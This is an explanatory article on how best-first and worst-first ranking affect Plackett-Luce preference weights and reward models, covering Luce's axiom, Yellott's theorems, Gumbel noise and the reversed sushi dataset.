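# Best-first and worst-first rankings: does the direction of ranking change the preference weights learned for AI systems?

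## How a ranking becomes a set of preference weights

Developers train and evaluate chatbots partly on judgments of which answers are better. The labeller who makes these judgments may be a person or another language model. A common task is to rank several answers to one question. A statistical model then uses many such rankings to assign each answer a number that expresses how strongly labellers prefer it.

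Suppose a labeller ranks four answers, A, B, C and D. In best-first ranking, or repeated selection, the labeller picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. In worst-first ranking, or repeated elimination, the labeller removes the worst of the four, then the worst of the remaining three, then the worse of the last two. Both methods can produce the same list, but under the standard model for rankings they imply different probabilities for it. The preference weights an analyst estimates can therefore depend on which method the analyst assumes.

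### Weights and the choice axiom

A choice set is whatever is on offer when the labeller makes one choice. At the start of a best-first ranking it holds all four answers; once A has gone to the top of the list, it holds B, C and D. The model gives each answer i a preference weight v(i), a positive number that statisticians also call its worth. The probability of picking i from a choice set S is its share of the total weight on offer:

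P(i from S) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over every j in S)

If the only options are A, B and C, with weights 6, 3 and 1, a labeller picks A as the best with probability 6/10.

The formula comes from an assumption that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, now known as Luce's choice axiom. It states that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on the other items available (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019, *Modelling rankings in R*). In the example, the odds of A over B are two to one whether or not C is available. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates Luce's result that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when weights of this kind exist, and that the probabilities fix the weights only up to a common multiplier. Weights of 60, 30 and 10 therefore describe the same preferences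 as 6, 3 and 1. Analysts often scale the weights to sum to one. Each weight is then the probability that its item comes first in a ranking of all the items, ties aside, according to a software guide on CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistics language R.

The axiom is a strong assumption, and real choices violate it. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer recount the best-known case, which the economist Gérard Debreu anticipated in 1960. A traveller who is indifferent among a yellow bus, a red bus and a train chooses each option half the time in any pair. The three options therefore have equal weights, and the axiom requires the traveller to choose each a third of the time when all three are available. But the traveller may well take the train more often than either bus, because the buses are nearly identical. The same problem could arise when two near-duplicate chatbot answers appear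 alongside a third, different one.

### From one choice to a whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices, each from a smaller set than the last. Its other namesake, the statistician Robin Plackett, derived the same formula in 1975. For the ranking A, B, C the labeller first picks A from all three answers and then picks B from the two that remain. C takes the last place without a choice. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the two stages:

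P(A, B, C) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C)) × v(B) / (v(B) + v(C))

With weights 6, 3 and 1 this is 6/10 × 3/4, or 0.45.

A worst-first version needs a rule for removals. Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2016), in *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks*, take the probability of removing an item to be inversely proportional to its worth, and call the result a reverse Plackett-Luce model. The weight 1/v(i) now does the work that v(i) did before. To end with the same ranking, the labeller first removes C from all three and then removes B from the pair A and B:

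P(A, B, C) = (1/v(C)) / (1/v(A) + 1/v(B) + 1/v(C)) × (1/v(B)) / (1/v(A) + 1/v(B))

The same three weights now give 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.444, which is close to 0.45. The difference is larger for the ranking A, C, B, which has a probability of 0.15 when the labeller works best-first and about 0.19 when the labeller works worst-first.

The worst-first formula uses the inverse of each weight, rather than some other decreasing function, because the two formulas should agree when there are only two answers, where choosing the better one is the same as removing the worse one. With inverse weights, the probability of removing B from the pair A and B is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)), which is also the probability of choosing A. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, shows that this agreement on pairs requires the worst-first weights to be the inverses of the best-first ones, apart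 from the arbitrary multiplier. In 1960 the choice theorists Block and Marschak, extending earlier results of Luce's, proved that with three or more answers the two formulas cannot agree on the probability of every ranking unless all the weights are equal.

Some authors write the backward model without the inverse, which can confuse readers who compare papers. In *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings*, Mollica and Tardella (2018) keep one formula and add a parameter for the order in which the ranker fills the positions. When that order runs from last place to first, an item's weight is proportional to its chance of being ranked last, so a large weight means the item is disliked. The inverse of that weight is the preference weight.

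### Scores and noise

Most work on AI systems uses the logarithm of the preference weight, called the option's score. The weights 6, 3 and 1 become scores of about 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Ratios of weights become differences between scores, and multiplying every weight by a constant adds a constant to every score, which changes no probability. Scores can take any value, whereas weights cannot be negative.

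The model can also be read as a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed score, random noise raises or lowers that score on each occasion, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Yellott proves in the 1977 paper that Luce's axiom is equivalent to a random utility model with scores log v and independent noise from the double exponential distribution, now usually called the Gumbel distribution. This distribution is steep on the left and has a long tail on the right, so an option occasionally gets a large boost but rarely a large penalty. Other noise distributions give the same predictions as Luce's axiom for choices between two options, but only the Gumbel does so once the experiment includes sets of three.

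In the example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is larger than A's 0.69 lead over B, so B beats A a third of the time.

This reading gives a shortcut for simulating rankings. *PLR* (2026), a method for ordering the worked examples in a language model's prompt, adds a separate draw of Gumbel noise to each score and sorts the totals from high to low. The sorted list has exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities, so the choices don't have to be simulated one at a time. The worst-first model can be simulated the same way by subtracting the noise instead of adding it. A labeller's occasional large errors are therefore overestimates of an answer under the best-first model and underestimates under the worst-first model.

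### Fitting the weights

Analysts usually estimate the weights from the rankings by maximum likelihood. For any set of weights, the model assigns a probability to each ranking, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole dataset. The analyst chooses the weights that make this product largest. If 30 of 40 labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting weights for A and B are in the ratio three to one, because the model then predicts the observed split. Longer rankings usually have no such simple solution, so a computer searches for the maximum.

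The search needs the rankings in the form of choices. Ragain and Ugander (2019), in *Choosing to Rank*, call the rule that splits a finished ranking into choices a choice representation, and repeated selection and repeated elimination are the two most natural ones. Applied to the ranking A, B, C, D they produce these lists:

| Step | Best-first split | Worst-first split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is the best of A, B, C, D | D is the worst of A, B, C, D |
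| 2 | B is the best of B, C, D | C is the worst of A, B, C |
| 3 | C is the best of C, D | B is the worst of A, B |

Ragain and Ugander prove that with either split, the probabilities of all possible rankings add up to one, whatever choice model the analyst uses. Fitting the ranking model therefore amounts to fitting a choice model to one column of the table. With many other ways of breaking up a ranking, the probabilities need a correction term to add up to one, and that term can be hard to compute.

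The two columns contain different comparisons. The best-first split compares A with all the other answers at once and ends with the two weakest, while the worst-first split ends with the two strongest. Tran and colleagues count this as an advantage of elimination when only the top of the list matters, because the obviously poor items have already been removed when the model has to separate the good ones.

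Standard software for the best-first model can also fit the worst-first model. The analyst reverses every ranking, so that the "winner" of each choice is the item the labeller would have removed, and then takes the reciprocal of each fitted weight (or flips the sign of each score).

When an item loses every comparison, maximum likelihood drives its score to minus infinity, because the fit keeps improving as the item's weight shrinks. To prevent this, Turner and colleagues add artificial comparisons that give every real item both a win and a loss against an imaginary item. This keeps the estimates finite and pulls them slightly towards one another.

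### From a table of weights to a reward model

So far each item has had its own weight, as in a survey where everyone ranks the same ten foods. But in chatbot training, labellers rank answers to thousands of questions, and most answers appear in only one ranking. The developer also wants scores for answers that nobody has ranked, which a table with one weight per item can't provide.

A reward model replaces the table with a function of the text. In the usual construction, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers add a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, the score of the answer given the question. The preference weight is the exponential of that score. Training still uses maximum likelihood, but it now adjusts the language model's internal parameters, so each adjustment can change the scores of all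 answers. Developers then use the trained reward model to score answers as another system produces them, and use those scores to steer that system's training.

When each question has two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Lambert calls this the most common form. But labellers often rank more than two answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked four to nine per question. A developer can train on such rankings with a pairwise loss, which uses all the two-answer comparisons, or a listwise loss, which uses the probability of the whole ranking.

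The listwise version usually assumes a best-first ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, describes the Plackett-Luce reward model as picking the next-best response from a pool that shrinks at every stage. The survey also calls this a "sequential elimination process", but each stage removes the best remaining response, whereas elimination in worst-first ranking removes the worst.

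### Three meanings of "order"

The word "order" can mean three different things in a ranking task, and one can change without the others changing.

The direction of elicitation is whether labellers are asked to rank from best to worst or from worst to best. Yellott (1980) gives the example of a listener who ranks three tones either from loudest to softest or from softest to loudest. The experimenter would expect a given order of loudness to turn up equally often under both instructions. A model with this property has reversibility. Labellers may also mix the two directions. Mollica and Tardella argue that people often have a clearer view of their favourite and least favourite items than of the middle, and they model a ranker who fills either the highest or the lowest free place at each stage. With four answers, the places can be filled in eight sequences, ranging from pure best-first to pure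 worst-first.

The direction of analysis is the direction in which the statistical model splits the finished ranking, as shown in the two columns of the table above. The analyst chooses it, often without noticing, because the standard Plackett-Luce model assumes best-first. It need not match anything a labeller did. Tran and colleagues fitted both versions to data from a Yahoo web-search competition, where documents had relevance grades from 0 to 4 and no ranking instruction was involved. With linear scoring functions, the worst-first model was slightly better at placing relevant documents near the top, scoring 0.503 against 0.495 on one standard measure. This result is evidence about which model predicts better, but not about how people rank.

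Screen position is where each answer sits when the labeller first sees it. A labeller who favours whatever appears on the left or at the top has a position bias, which can occur whether they rank best-first or worst-first. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that instructs language models acting as judges not to let the order of presentation influence their decision. Shuffling the answers between labellers counters position bias but does not change the direction of elicitation.

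With screen position set aside, two questions remain. The first is whether people produce different rankings when the instruction changes direction. An experimenter can test this without a model of choice by giving comparable groups opposite instructions and counting how often each finished ranking occurs. The second is whether the model returns different preference weights from the same rankings when the analyst changes direction. The analyst can test this without new labellers by fitting the model to one set of rankings twice, once in each direction. Even if labellers rank identically under both instructions, the two fits could produce different weights.

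## Luce's theorem that the two directions cannot agree

With unequal weights, the best-first and worst-first formulas can agree on some rankings but never on all of them. Luce proved the first version of this result in his 1959 monograph *Individual Choice Behavior*. Block and Marschak extended it in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a 1959 discussion paper that appeared in print in 1960. Yellott's 1980 paper restates the result as a conflict among three assumptions. Each seems harmless on its own, but all three can hold together only if the labeller is indifferent among all the options.

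### The three assumptions

Suppose a labeller sees the same three answers, 1, 2 and 3, many times. Sometimes the labeller is asked to rank them best-first and sometimes worst-first. At other times the labeller only has to name the best, or the worst, of all three or of a pair.

One assumption is that a single random utility model governs choices and rankings made under the same instruction. Each answer has a momentary value to the labeller, who picks the answer with the highest value or, when asked for a ranking, lists all the answers in order of value. The probability of picking answer 1 from three answers is then the total probability of the two rankings that start with 1. The probability of preferring 1 to 2 when only those two are offered is the total probability of the three rankings that put 1 ahead of 2. The same holds for worst-first judgments, which may have their own momentary values.

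Another assumption is that ranking is a series of independent choices. The probability of the ranking 1, 2, 3 is the probability of picking 1 from all three, times the probability of picking 2 when the labeller is shown only 2 and 3.

The last condition is reversibility. A worst-first labeller who names 3, then 2, then 1 has expressed the same preferences as a best-first labeller who names 1, then 2, then 3, so the two sequences should be equally likely.

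### The proof

The random utility assumption and the independent stages together give Luce's choice axiom. Three rankings put 1 ahead of 2, namely 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 3-1-2. Writing each as a product of stages gives

P(1 over 2) = P(1 from all) × P(2 over 3) + P(1 from all) × P(3 over 2) + P(3 from all) × P(1 over 2)

The two terms that begin with P(1 from all) add up to P(1 from all), because either 2 beats 3 or 3 beats 2. Solving for P(1 over 2) leaves

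P(1 over 2) = P(1 from all) / (P(1 from all) + P(2 from all))

This is the choice axiom for three options, so preference weights v(1), v(2) and v(3) exist. The same argument gives a set of removal weights for worst-first judgments.

Reversibility now ties the two sets together. Agreement on pairs makes the removal weights 1/v(1), 1/v(2) and 1/v(3), up to the usual common multiplier. For triples, the ranking i, j, k must have the same probability in both directions:

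v(i) / (v(i) + v(j) + v(k)) × v(j) / (v(j) + v(k)) = (1/v(k)) / (1/v(i) + 1/v(j) + 1/v(k)) × (1/v(j)) / (1/v(i) + 1/v(j))

After the fractions are cleared, almost everything cancels and what remains is

v(i) × v(k) = v(j)²

So the two directions agree on a ranking only when the weight of its middle item is the geometric mean of the other two. Reversibility requires this for all six rankings, and each item is in the middle of some ranking. Putting item 1 in the middle gives v(2)v(3) = v(1)², and putting item 2 there gives v(1)v(3) = v(2)². Dividing one equation by the other gives v(1)³ = v(2)³, and the same step works for the remaining pairs. The weights are therefore all equal, and each ranking has probability 1/6.

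The algebra also shows that the best-first model gives a ranking the higher probability when its middle item is stronger than the geometric mean of its neighbours, and the worst-first model does so when the middle item is weaker. The disagreement persists in longer lists, because any three items within them obey the same formulas.

### An example with weights 4, 2 and 1

Let the weights be 4, 2 and 1, so that the removal weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. All the probabilities are then whole numbers of 105ths:

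| Ranking | Best-first | Worst-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 40 | 40 |
| 1-3-2 | 20 | 24 |
| 2-1-3 | 24 | 20 |
| 2-3-1 | 6 | 10 |
| 3-1-2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3-2-1 | 5 | 5 |

For the ranking 1-3-2, the best-first labeller picks 1 from all three (4/7) and then 3 over 2 (1/3), so the ranking has probability 4/21, or 20/105. The worst-first labeller removes 2 from all three (2/7) and then 3 from the remaining pair (4/5), so the probability is 8/35, or 24/105. The rankings 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 have the same frequency in both columns because item 2 is in the middle and its weight happens to be the geometric mean of 4 and 1.

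The two columns imply identical preferences between any two items. Item 1 is ahead of item 2 in 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 3-1-2, which add up to 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 in the best-first column and 40 + 24 + 6 = 70 in the worst-first column. In both columns, item 1 is ahead of item 3 in 84 cases out of 105, and item 2 is ahead of item 3 in 70. An analyst who counted only how often each item beat each other item could not tell the direction of ranking, however many rankings there were.

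The columns differ in where items end up. Under the best-first model, the labeller puts item 1, the strong item, at the top 60 times in 105, in the middle 34 times and at the bottom 11 times. Under the worst-first model, the labeller puts it at the top 64 times, in the middle 26 times and at the bottom 15 times. For item 3, the weak item, the middle counts are reversed, with 26 under the best-first model and 34 under the worst-first model.

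Weights fitted to either column therefore depend on whether the analyst assumes best-first or worst-first ranking. This matters in practice when developers train reward models on rankings.

### Which assumption is at fault?

Luce's original theorem concerned random utility models, and according to Marden's *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (2017), both Luce and Yellott seem to have counted the result against those models. Marden disagrees and proves it again without random utilities. He assumes that Luce's axiom holds both for picking the best and for picking the worst, and that the two procedures agree on the probability of each ranking. It again follows that the weights must be equal. Because the result isn't specific to random utility models, Marden thinks it "hardly fair" to blame them. In his view, the reasons for accepting the axiom for best choices should not also persuade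 someone to accept it for worst choices.

The conflict remains even without the assumption of independent stages. De Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, assume only that best and worst choices come from a single probability distribution over rankings, with the best item at the top of the ranking and the worst at the bottom. They show that best choices and worst choices can both obey Luce's axiom only if every option is equally likely to be chosen.

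Their method is to work out the worst choices that a given set of best choices implies. The probability that item 1 is last of three is

1 − P(1 over 2) − P(1 over 3) + P(1 from all)

where the final term corrects for subtracting the cases in which item 1 beats both of the others twice. In the example this is 1 − 2/3 − 4/5 + 4/7, which is 11/105, as in the best-first column. Luce's formula with inverse weights would make it 1/7, or 15/105. De Palma and Kilani also look at a version of the model in which the noise on different options is correlated. The best choices still follow Luce's formula, so the same calculation applies and the worst choices are just as far from it.

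*On L-decomposability of random orderings* (Csiszár, 2009) helps locate the conflict more exactly. It shows that a ranking model splits into successive best choices exactly when, for any cut-off, the order of the items above it is independent of the order of those below, given which items are above. This condition stays the same when the ranking is reversed, so every model that splits into successive best choices, including the Plackett-Luce model, also splits into successive worst choices.

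To reproduce the best-first column of the table from the bottom up, a labeller would first remove item 3, 2 or 1 with probabilities 64/105, 30/105 and 11/105 respectively. If item 3 is removed first, the labeller must then rank 1 ahead of 2 with probability 40/64, or 62.5%, although the same labeller prefers 1 to 2 in 66.7% of cases when that pair stands alone. If item 1 is removed first, the probability of preferring 2 to 3 must drop from 66.7% to 6/11, or about 54.5%. The column can be reproduced in these stages, but the odds within a pair then depend on which item the labeller removed earlier, which Luce's axiom rules out.

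### Yellott's explanation

The proof is short, but it doesn't show why an axiom about odds should have anything to do with the direction of ranking. Yellott complained that the theorem looks like an algebraic accident, and found an explanation in the shape of the noise distribution.

The Gumbel noise behind Luce's axiom has a long right tail. About 4.2% of draws fall more than two standard deviations above the mean, and less than 0.1% fall more than two below it.

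A labeller choosing which item to remove looks for the lowest total, which is the same as flipping the sign of every total and looking for the highest. Flipping the signs moves the long tail of the noise to the left. For removals to obey Luce's axiom too, the flipped noise would also have to be Gumbel, up to a shift and a change of scale, since neither can be inferred from choices. The Gumbel distribution is not symmetric, so its mirror image does not meet this condition.

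The argument so far left open whether two noise distributions could give different probabilities for some choices but the same probabilities for rankings, or the reverse. Yellott's 1980 paper proves that this cannot happen in models made of fixed scores plus noise. Two such models are indistinguishable by rankings of n items exactly when they are indistinguishable by choices among up to n items, even though a ranking has n! possible results and a single choice has only n. Because choices among three items already single out the Gumbel distribution, rankings of three items do too, so the mirror-image model must be a different one.

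The numbers in the table are small because the Gumbel distribution is only mildly lopsided compared with, say, an exponential distribution, which has no left tail.

Yellott's 1977 paper describes two ways a labeller might find the worst answer. In the first, the labeller forms a noisy impression of how good each answer is and picks the lowest. This reverses both the score and the noise, and the removals violate Luce's axiom. In the second, the labeller judges how bad each answer is, which reverses only the scores. The noise then occasionally makes an answer look much worse than it is, just as it occasionally makes one look much better in a search for the best. These removals follow Luce's formula with weights 1/v and agree with best choices on every pair.

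The worst-first column of the table is based on this second procedure. But a labeller who forms one impression of each answer and writes down the resulting order will produce the same rankings from either end, whatever the noise distribution. If the noise is Gumbel, the rankings will have the frequencies in the best-first column even when the labeller is told to start with the worst. So the theorem implies that if people produce the same rankings in both directions, Luce's formula can be right for at most one of them. It doesn't imply that changing the direction will change the rankings.

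Rankings collected in one direction cannot show whether the labeller formed impressions once or formed them again at each stage, because both procedures give the same probabilities when the noise is Gumbel. Marden is inclined to call this coincidence "a bit of a fluke", but says he may be wrong.

### Models in which direction makes no difference

Symmetric noise always gives a reversible model, for any number of items. The best-known case is the normal-noise model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Suppose three items have equally spaced scores, chosen so that item 1 beats item 2, and item 2 beats item 3, two thirds of the time. The normal model then gives the six rankings, in the order of the table, frequencies of about 39.9, 22.3, 22.3, 7.8, 7.8 and 4.9 out of 105. These are close to the averages of the best-first and worst-first columns. The rankings 1-3-2 and 2-1-3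 have the same frequency in the normal model, whereas Luce's model has to assign 20 to one and 24 to the other.

For most familiar kinds of noise, symmetry is also necessary for reversibility. Yellott proves that if the noise has a Fourier transform that is never zero, the model is reversible for three or more items only when the noise is symmetric. The normal, gamma and Gumbel distributions all meet this condition. Gamma and Gumbel noise are asymmetric, so models that use them are irreversible.

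Some distributions whose Fourier transform vanishes in places are exceptions. Yellott constructs one with density sinc²(x) × (1 + sin 2πnx), where sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx). Its graph is a symmetric hump overlaid with a fast ripple, and only the ripple is asymmetric. Rankings depend on differences between the noise terms, so a frequency in one item's noise matters only if frequencies in the other items' noise can cancel it. With n items or fewer, the others' low frequencies add up to too little to cancel the ripple, so the asymmetry has no effect. With n + 1 items they can cancel it, and the asymmetry affects the rankings. The version with n = 3 is therefore reversible for three items but not for four. No asymmetric noise that is independent and identically distributed across items is reversible for every number of items. Yellott's density also seems an unlikely choice for modelling a labeller.

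Models without scores and noise can be reversible too. The Mallows model starts from a reference order and multiplies the probability of a ranking by a fixed factor for each pair of items that the ranking puts in the opposite order. If the reference order is 1-2-3 and the factor is one half, the six frequencies are 40, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 5 out of 105. Reading a list from the bottom doesn't change which pairs disagree with the reference, so the direction makes no difference. Ragain and Ugander note that the Mallows model is reversible and that none of the other choice models in their comparison is. The richer ones, which they try on sushi preference data, contain Luce's model as a special case, so they are irreversible too.

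The Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, a less familiar relative of the Plackett-Luce model, also keeps one weight per item but is reversible. In this model, which Marden describes, the labeller compares every pair independently, with odds given by the ratio of the two weights. If the results form a consistent ranking, the labeller reports it, and otherwise starts again. With weights 4, 2 and 1, the six possible rankings have frequencies of 32, 16, 16, 4, 4 and 2 out of 74. Pairwise comparisons have no direction, so replacing each weight with its inverse and reading the list from the bottom gives the same frequencies. However, the normalising constant adds up a term for every possible ranking, which becomes unwieldy for long lists. The ratio of two weights also no longer gives the odds that one item is ranked above the other. In the finished rankings, item 1 is ahead of item 2 about 70% of the time,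 although it wins only two thirds of their separate comparisons.

### Ranking as a race

Nagpal (2025) points out in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* that the Plackett-Luce formula is identical to one used in the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients survive. A patient's hazard is the rate of dying at a given moment among those still alive. Under the model, one patient's hazard is always the same multiple of another's. To estimate these multiples, statisticians divide, for each death, the hazard of the patient who died by the total hazard of everyone who was alive just before. If we replace patients with items, deaths with choices and hazards with preference weights, this fraction is the probability that an item is ranked next in a best-first ranking.

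Suppose three alarm clocks ring at random, at average rates of 4, 2 and 1 an hour, and are memoryless, meaning that a clock's chance of ringing in the next minute does not depend on how long it has been running. Clock 1 rings first with probability 4/7. The other two then behave as if they had just started, so clock 2 rings before clock 3 with probability 2/3. The order 1-2-3 therefore has probability 8/21, or 40/105, as in the table. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on ranked survey data, links these clocks to random utilities by noting that flipping the sign of a Gumbel variable and taking the exponential gives a memoryless waiting time, so a high total utility corresponds to an early ring.

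This picture helps explain the asymmetry. The race is memoryless seen from the start but not from the finish, because the later the last clock rings, the longer the others had to ring before it. Let x be the probability that clock 3 has rung by some given moment. Under proportional hazards, the probability that clock 1 has not yet rung is (1 − x)⁴. For Luce's formula to work from the back of the race as well, the probability that clock 1 has rung would have to be a power of x. But 1 − (1 − x)⁴ is close to 4x when x is small and reaches 1 when x is 1, and no power of x does both. The formula can hold in both directions only if the clocks have equal rates.

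Nagpal doesn't discuss the direction of ranking, and the paper's notation is inconsistent about it. The paper defines item i as preferred to item j when i has the higher utility, but its Cox formula compares each item with those whose utility is at least as high, so the item with the lowest utility leaves first. If utility is a rating on a five-point scale, one of Nagpal's examples, this is worst-first ranking, and a bad answer has a large hazard. If utility is the running time of generated code, another of the examples, a low value is good and the formula is best-first. Proportional hazards of utilities, taken literally as values where higher is better, therefore lead to the reverse Plackett-Luce model. The standard model needs proportional hazards of a quantity where lower is better.

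The race is mathematically the same as Gumbel noise on a different scale, so it cannot settle which direction suits human labellers. It does reveal a second restriction, the one Nagpal stresses. Under proportional hazards, the curves showing how the utilities of two answers are distributed can never cross. They may well cross in practice when one answer is bland and the other is loved by half the labellers and detested by the other half. The model will then tend to misjudge preferences whichever way the analyst reads the rankings.

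### Is the difference large enough to detect?

Yellott ran a computer search over possible weights for three items and reported that the probability of a ranking never differs between the two directions by more than 0.05. He concluded that the difference "would be practically impossible to detect experimentally". For example, with weights of 4, 4 and 1, a ranking that puts the weak item between the two strong ones has a probability of 4/45 under the best-first model and 6/45 under the worst-first model, a gap of 0.044.

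That verdict was reasonable for a laboratory in 1980, but it depends on the number of rankings. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns labellers to a best-first group and a worst-first group, and their rankings follow the two columns of the 4-2-1 table exactly. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level.

If the test compares only how often the ranking 1-3-2 occurs, the two probabilities are p = 20/105 = 0.190 and q = 24/105 = 0.229. The usual formula for the number of rankings in each group is

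n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% level and the 80% chance of detection. Unrounded values give 7.85 × 0.3305 / 0.00145, or about 1,790 rankings per group.

Comparing all six frequencies at once is more efficient. The natural test is a chi-squared test with five degrees of freedom, which reaches 80% power when

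n × (sum of (p − q)² / (p + q) over the six rankings) = 12.83

The rankings 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 contribute nothing. The rankings 1-3-2 and 2-1-3 contribute 16/44 each, in units of 1/105, and 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 contribute 16/16 each, for a total of 2.73/105, or 0.0260. So n is 12.83 / 0.0260, or about 500 per group. Most of the evidence comes from 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, which are rarer, so a difference of 4 cases in 105 is large relative to their frequencies of 6 and 10. An experimenter who roughly knew the weights in advance and tested only for the predicted pattern would need about 300.

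More items make the difference easier to detect. With four items of weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the same sum over all 24 rankings is 0.084, more than three times as large. The chi-squared test then needs only about 260 rankings per group, although some rankings would be so rare that the test's approximation becomes unreliable.

Online experiments with a thousand participants are now routine, and that is easily enough to detect the difference. Existing chatbot datasets are less helpful than their size suggests, because the calculation assumes several hundred rankings of the same three answers under each instruction, while a typical dataset has many questions with one ranking each. An analyst could pool the questions, but would have to trust a model to supply the weights.

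Yellott's bound also concerns absolute differences and can hide large relative ones. With two good answers of weight 100 and a poor one of weight 1, the best-first model puts the poor answer top once in 201 rankings, because it has to win only one draw. The worst-first model puts it top about once in 5,150, because it has to survive two rounds of removal. The gap between these probabilities is only 0.005, but an analyst who sees a few such upsets will draw very different conclusions about the poor answer's score under the two models.

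Marden conjectures that all reasonable noise distributions give roughly the same choice probabilities, too similar to tell apart in most experiments. In the 4-2-1 example, the normal model lies about halfway between the two columns, so distinguishing it from either one would take roughly four times as many rankings as distinguishing the columns from each other, or about 2,000 per group. That is a lot for a psychology experiment, though not for a large online survey in which everyone ranks the same items.

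## The sushi rankings that were read backwards

The computer scientist Toshihiro Kamishima asked 5,000 people to rank the same ten types of sushi. Researchers often use these complete rankings to test ranking models, but for some years many of them read the rankings backwards. According to Ragain and Ugander, the data were originally reported with low numbers for the types each person liked least. A later correction established that low numbers mean high preference, so some earlier analyses had treated each person's least favourite sushi as the favourite. PrefLib's *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014), the dataset's page in an online library of preference data, carries a notice that the library's copy was wrongly converted and has been correct since January 2016. The notice doesn't specify the error, so it is unclear whether it was the same reversal.

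Respondents sorted the ten types in order of preference. The public descriptions of the survey don't record whether they had to start with their most or least favorite type, and a person sorting ten items may do neither, so the direction of elicitation is unknown. The mix-up changed only the direction of analysis.

### What a reversed file does to the weights

Fitting the standard best-first model to reversed lists is the same as fitting the worst-first model to the correct lists. Taking the reciprocal of every weight therefore puts the favourites back on top, but it gives the worst-first weights, which usually differ from the weights the best-first model would give on the correct lists.

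Suppose the true process is best-first with weights 4, 2 and 1, and the analyst has so many rankings that their frequencies match the model exactly. Fitting the reversed lists by maximum likelihood and taking reciprocals gives weights of about 3.67, 1.99 and 1. The ratio of the strongest item's weight to the weakest's is now 8% too low, and more data would not correct it. Most of the change comes from the choices between the last two items left. Among the rankings that put item 3 last, item 1 is ahead of item 2 only 62.5% of the time, and in the worst-first model this share directly measures their relative strength. The analyst can fully correct the mistake only by turning the lists round and fitting the model again.

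### Why both directions give valid probabilities

Ragain and Ugander showed that the probabilities of complete rankings add up to one whether the rankings are built best-first or worst-first. This holds for any choice model, meaning any rule that gives the probability of each pick from each choice set. Luce's formula is the basic example.

Drawing the ranking process as a tree shows why the result holds. At the root, all ten types of sushi are available, and there is one branch for each possible first pick. Each branch leads to a fork with nine options, then eight, and so on. The probabilities at every fork add up to one, and every complete ranking corresponds to exactly one path through the tree, so the probabilities of all the rankings also add up to one. The tree is the same whether each pick fills the highest free place, as in repeated selection, or the lowest, as in repeated elimination.

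The argument works for any order of filling the places, as long as that order is fixed in advance, so a labeller could start with third place. Ragain and Ugander prove a converse when the number of items is prime, showing that any split that treats all items alike and gives valid probabilities under every choice model must fill the places in some fixed order. They conjecture that the same is true for other numbers of items.

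Splitting a ranking into all its pairwise comparisons doesn't have this property. If every comparison among three items is a coin toss, each of the six rankings gets a probability of 1/8, so the total is only 3/4. The total is one if every comparison has a certain winner. The correction therefore depends on the preferences being estimated and has to be included in the fitting.

### Lists that stop early

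Voters and survey respondents often rank only their favourites. An analyst can model such a top-k list with repeated selection by stopping after k picks. The probabilities of all possible top-k lists still add up to one.

Elimination is harder, because the unlisted items would have been removed first and nobody recorded their order. Ragain and Ugander keep only the removals among the listed items. For a list A, B, C, the model removes C from the three and then B from the remaining pair. The probabilities of the six possible orders of any three items add up to one, so the total across all lists equals the number of possible sets of three. For lists of k items chosen from n, that number is (n choose k), and Ragain and Ugander divide every probability by it to make the total one.

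As a result, every set of k items is equally likely to be the top k, so no top-k list can have a probability above 1 / (n choose k). With 12 candidates and three places, there are 220 possible sets, so the model can't give any list a probability above 1/220, even if every voter lists the same three candidates in the same order. Repeated selection can give that list a probability arbitrarily close to one.

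The ceiling comes from this way of handling short lists, not from elimination itself. If a voter really does eliminate all 12 candidates one by one and then reports the last three, the probability of that report is the sum over all the orders in which the other nine could have gone. There are 362,880 such orders, but a computer only has to track the 512 possible sets of eliminated candidates. This version can give a popular list a high probability because it uses the information about which candidates are missing. Its drawback is that the number of sets doubles with each extra unlisted candidate.

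### Which direction predicts better?

Ragain and Ugander compared the two directions on real rankings. They divided each dataset into five parts and measured how well models fitted to four of them predicted the fifth, using each part as the test once. They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to an unseen ranking, averaged over rankings. Lower scores mean better predictions.

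They also tried richer choice models. In the context-dependent model, an option's score is a sum of terms, one for each of the other options on offer, so a tuna roll can lose more of its appeal when plain tuna is available than when egg is. Each option has one list of numbers describing its features and another describing its effect on the other options. The model's dimension is the length of these lists.

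| Data | Choice model | Best-first | Worst-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Luce | 14.24 ± 0.02 | 14.13 ± 0.02 |
| Sushi | Context-dependent, 8 dimensions | 13.47 ± 0.02 | 13.49 ± 0.03 |
| Dublin North election, 2002 | Luce | 8.36 ± 0.02 | 8.69 ± 0.02 |
| Nascar races, 2002 | Luce | 113.0 ± 1.4 | 119.0 ± 2.1 |

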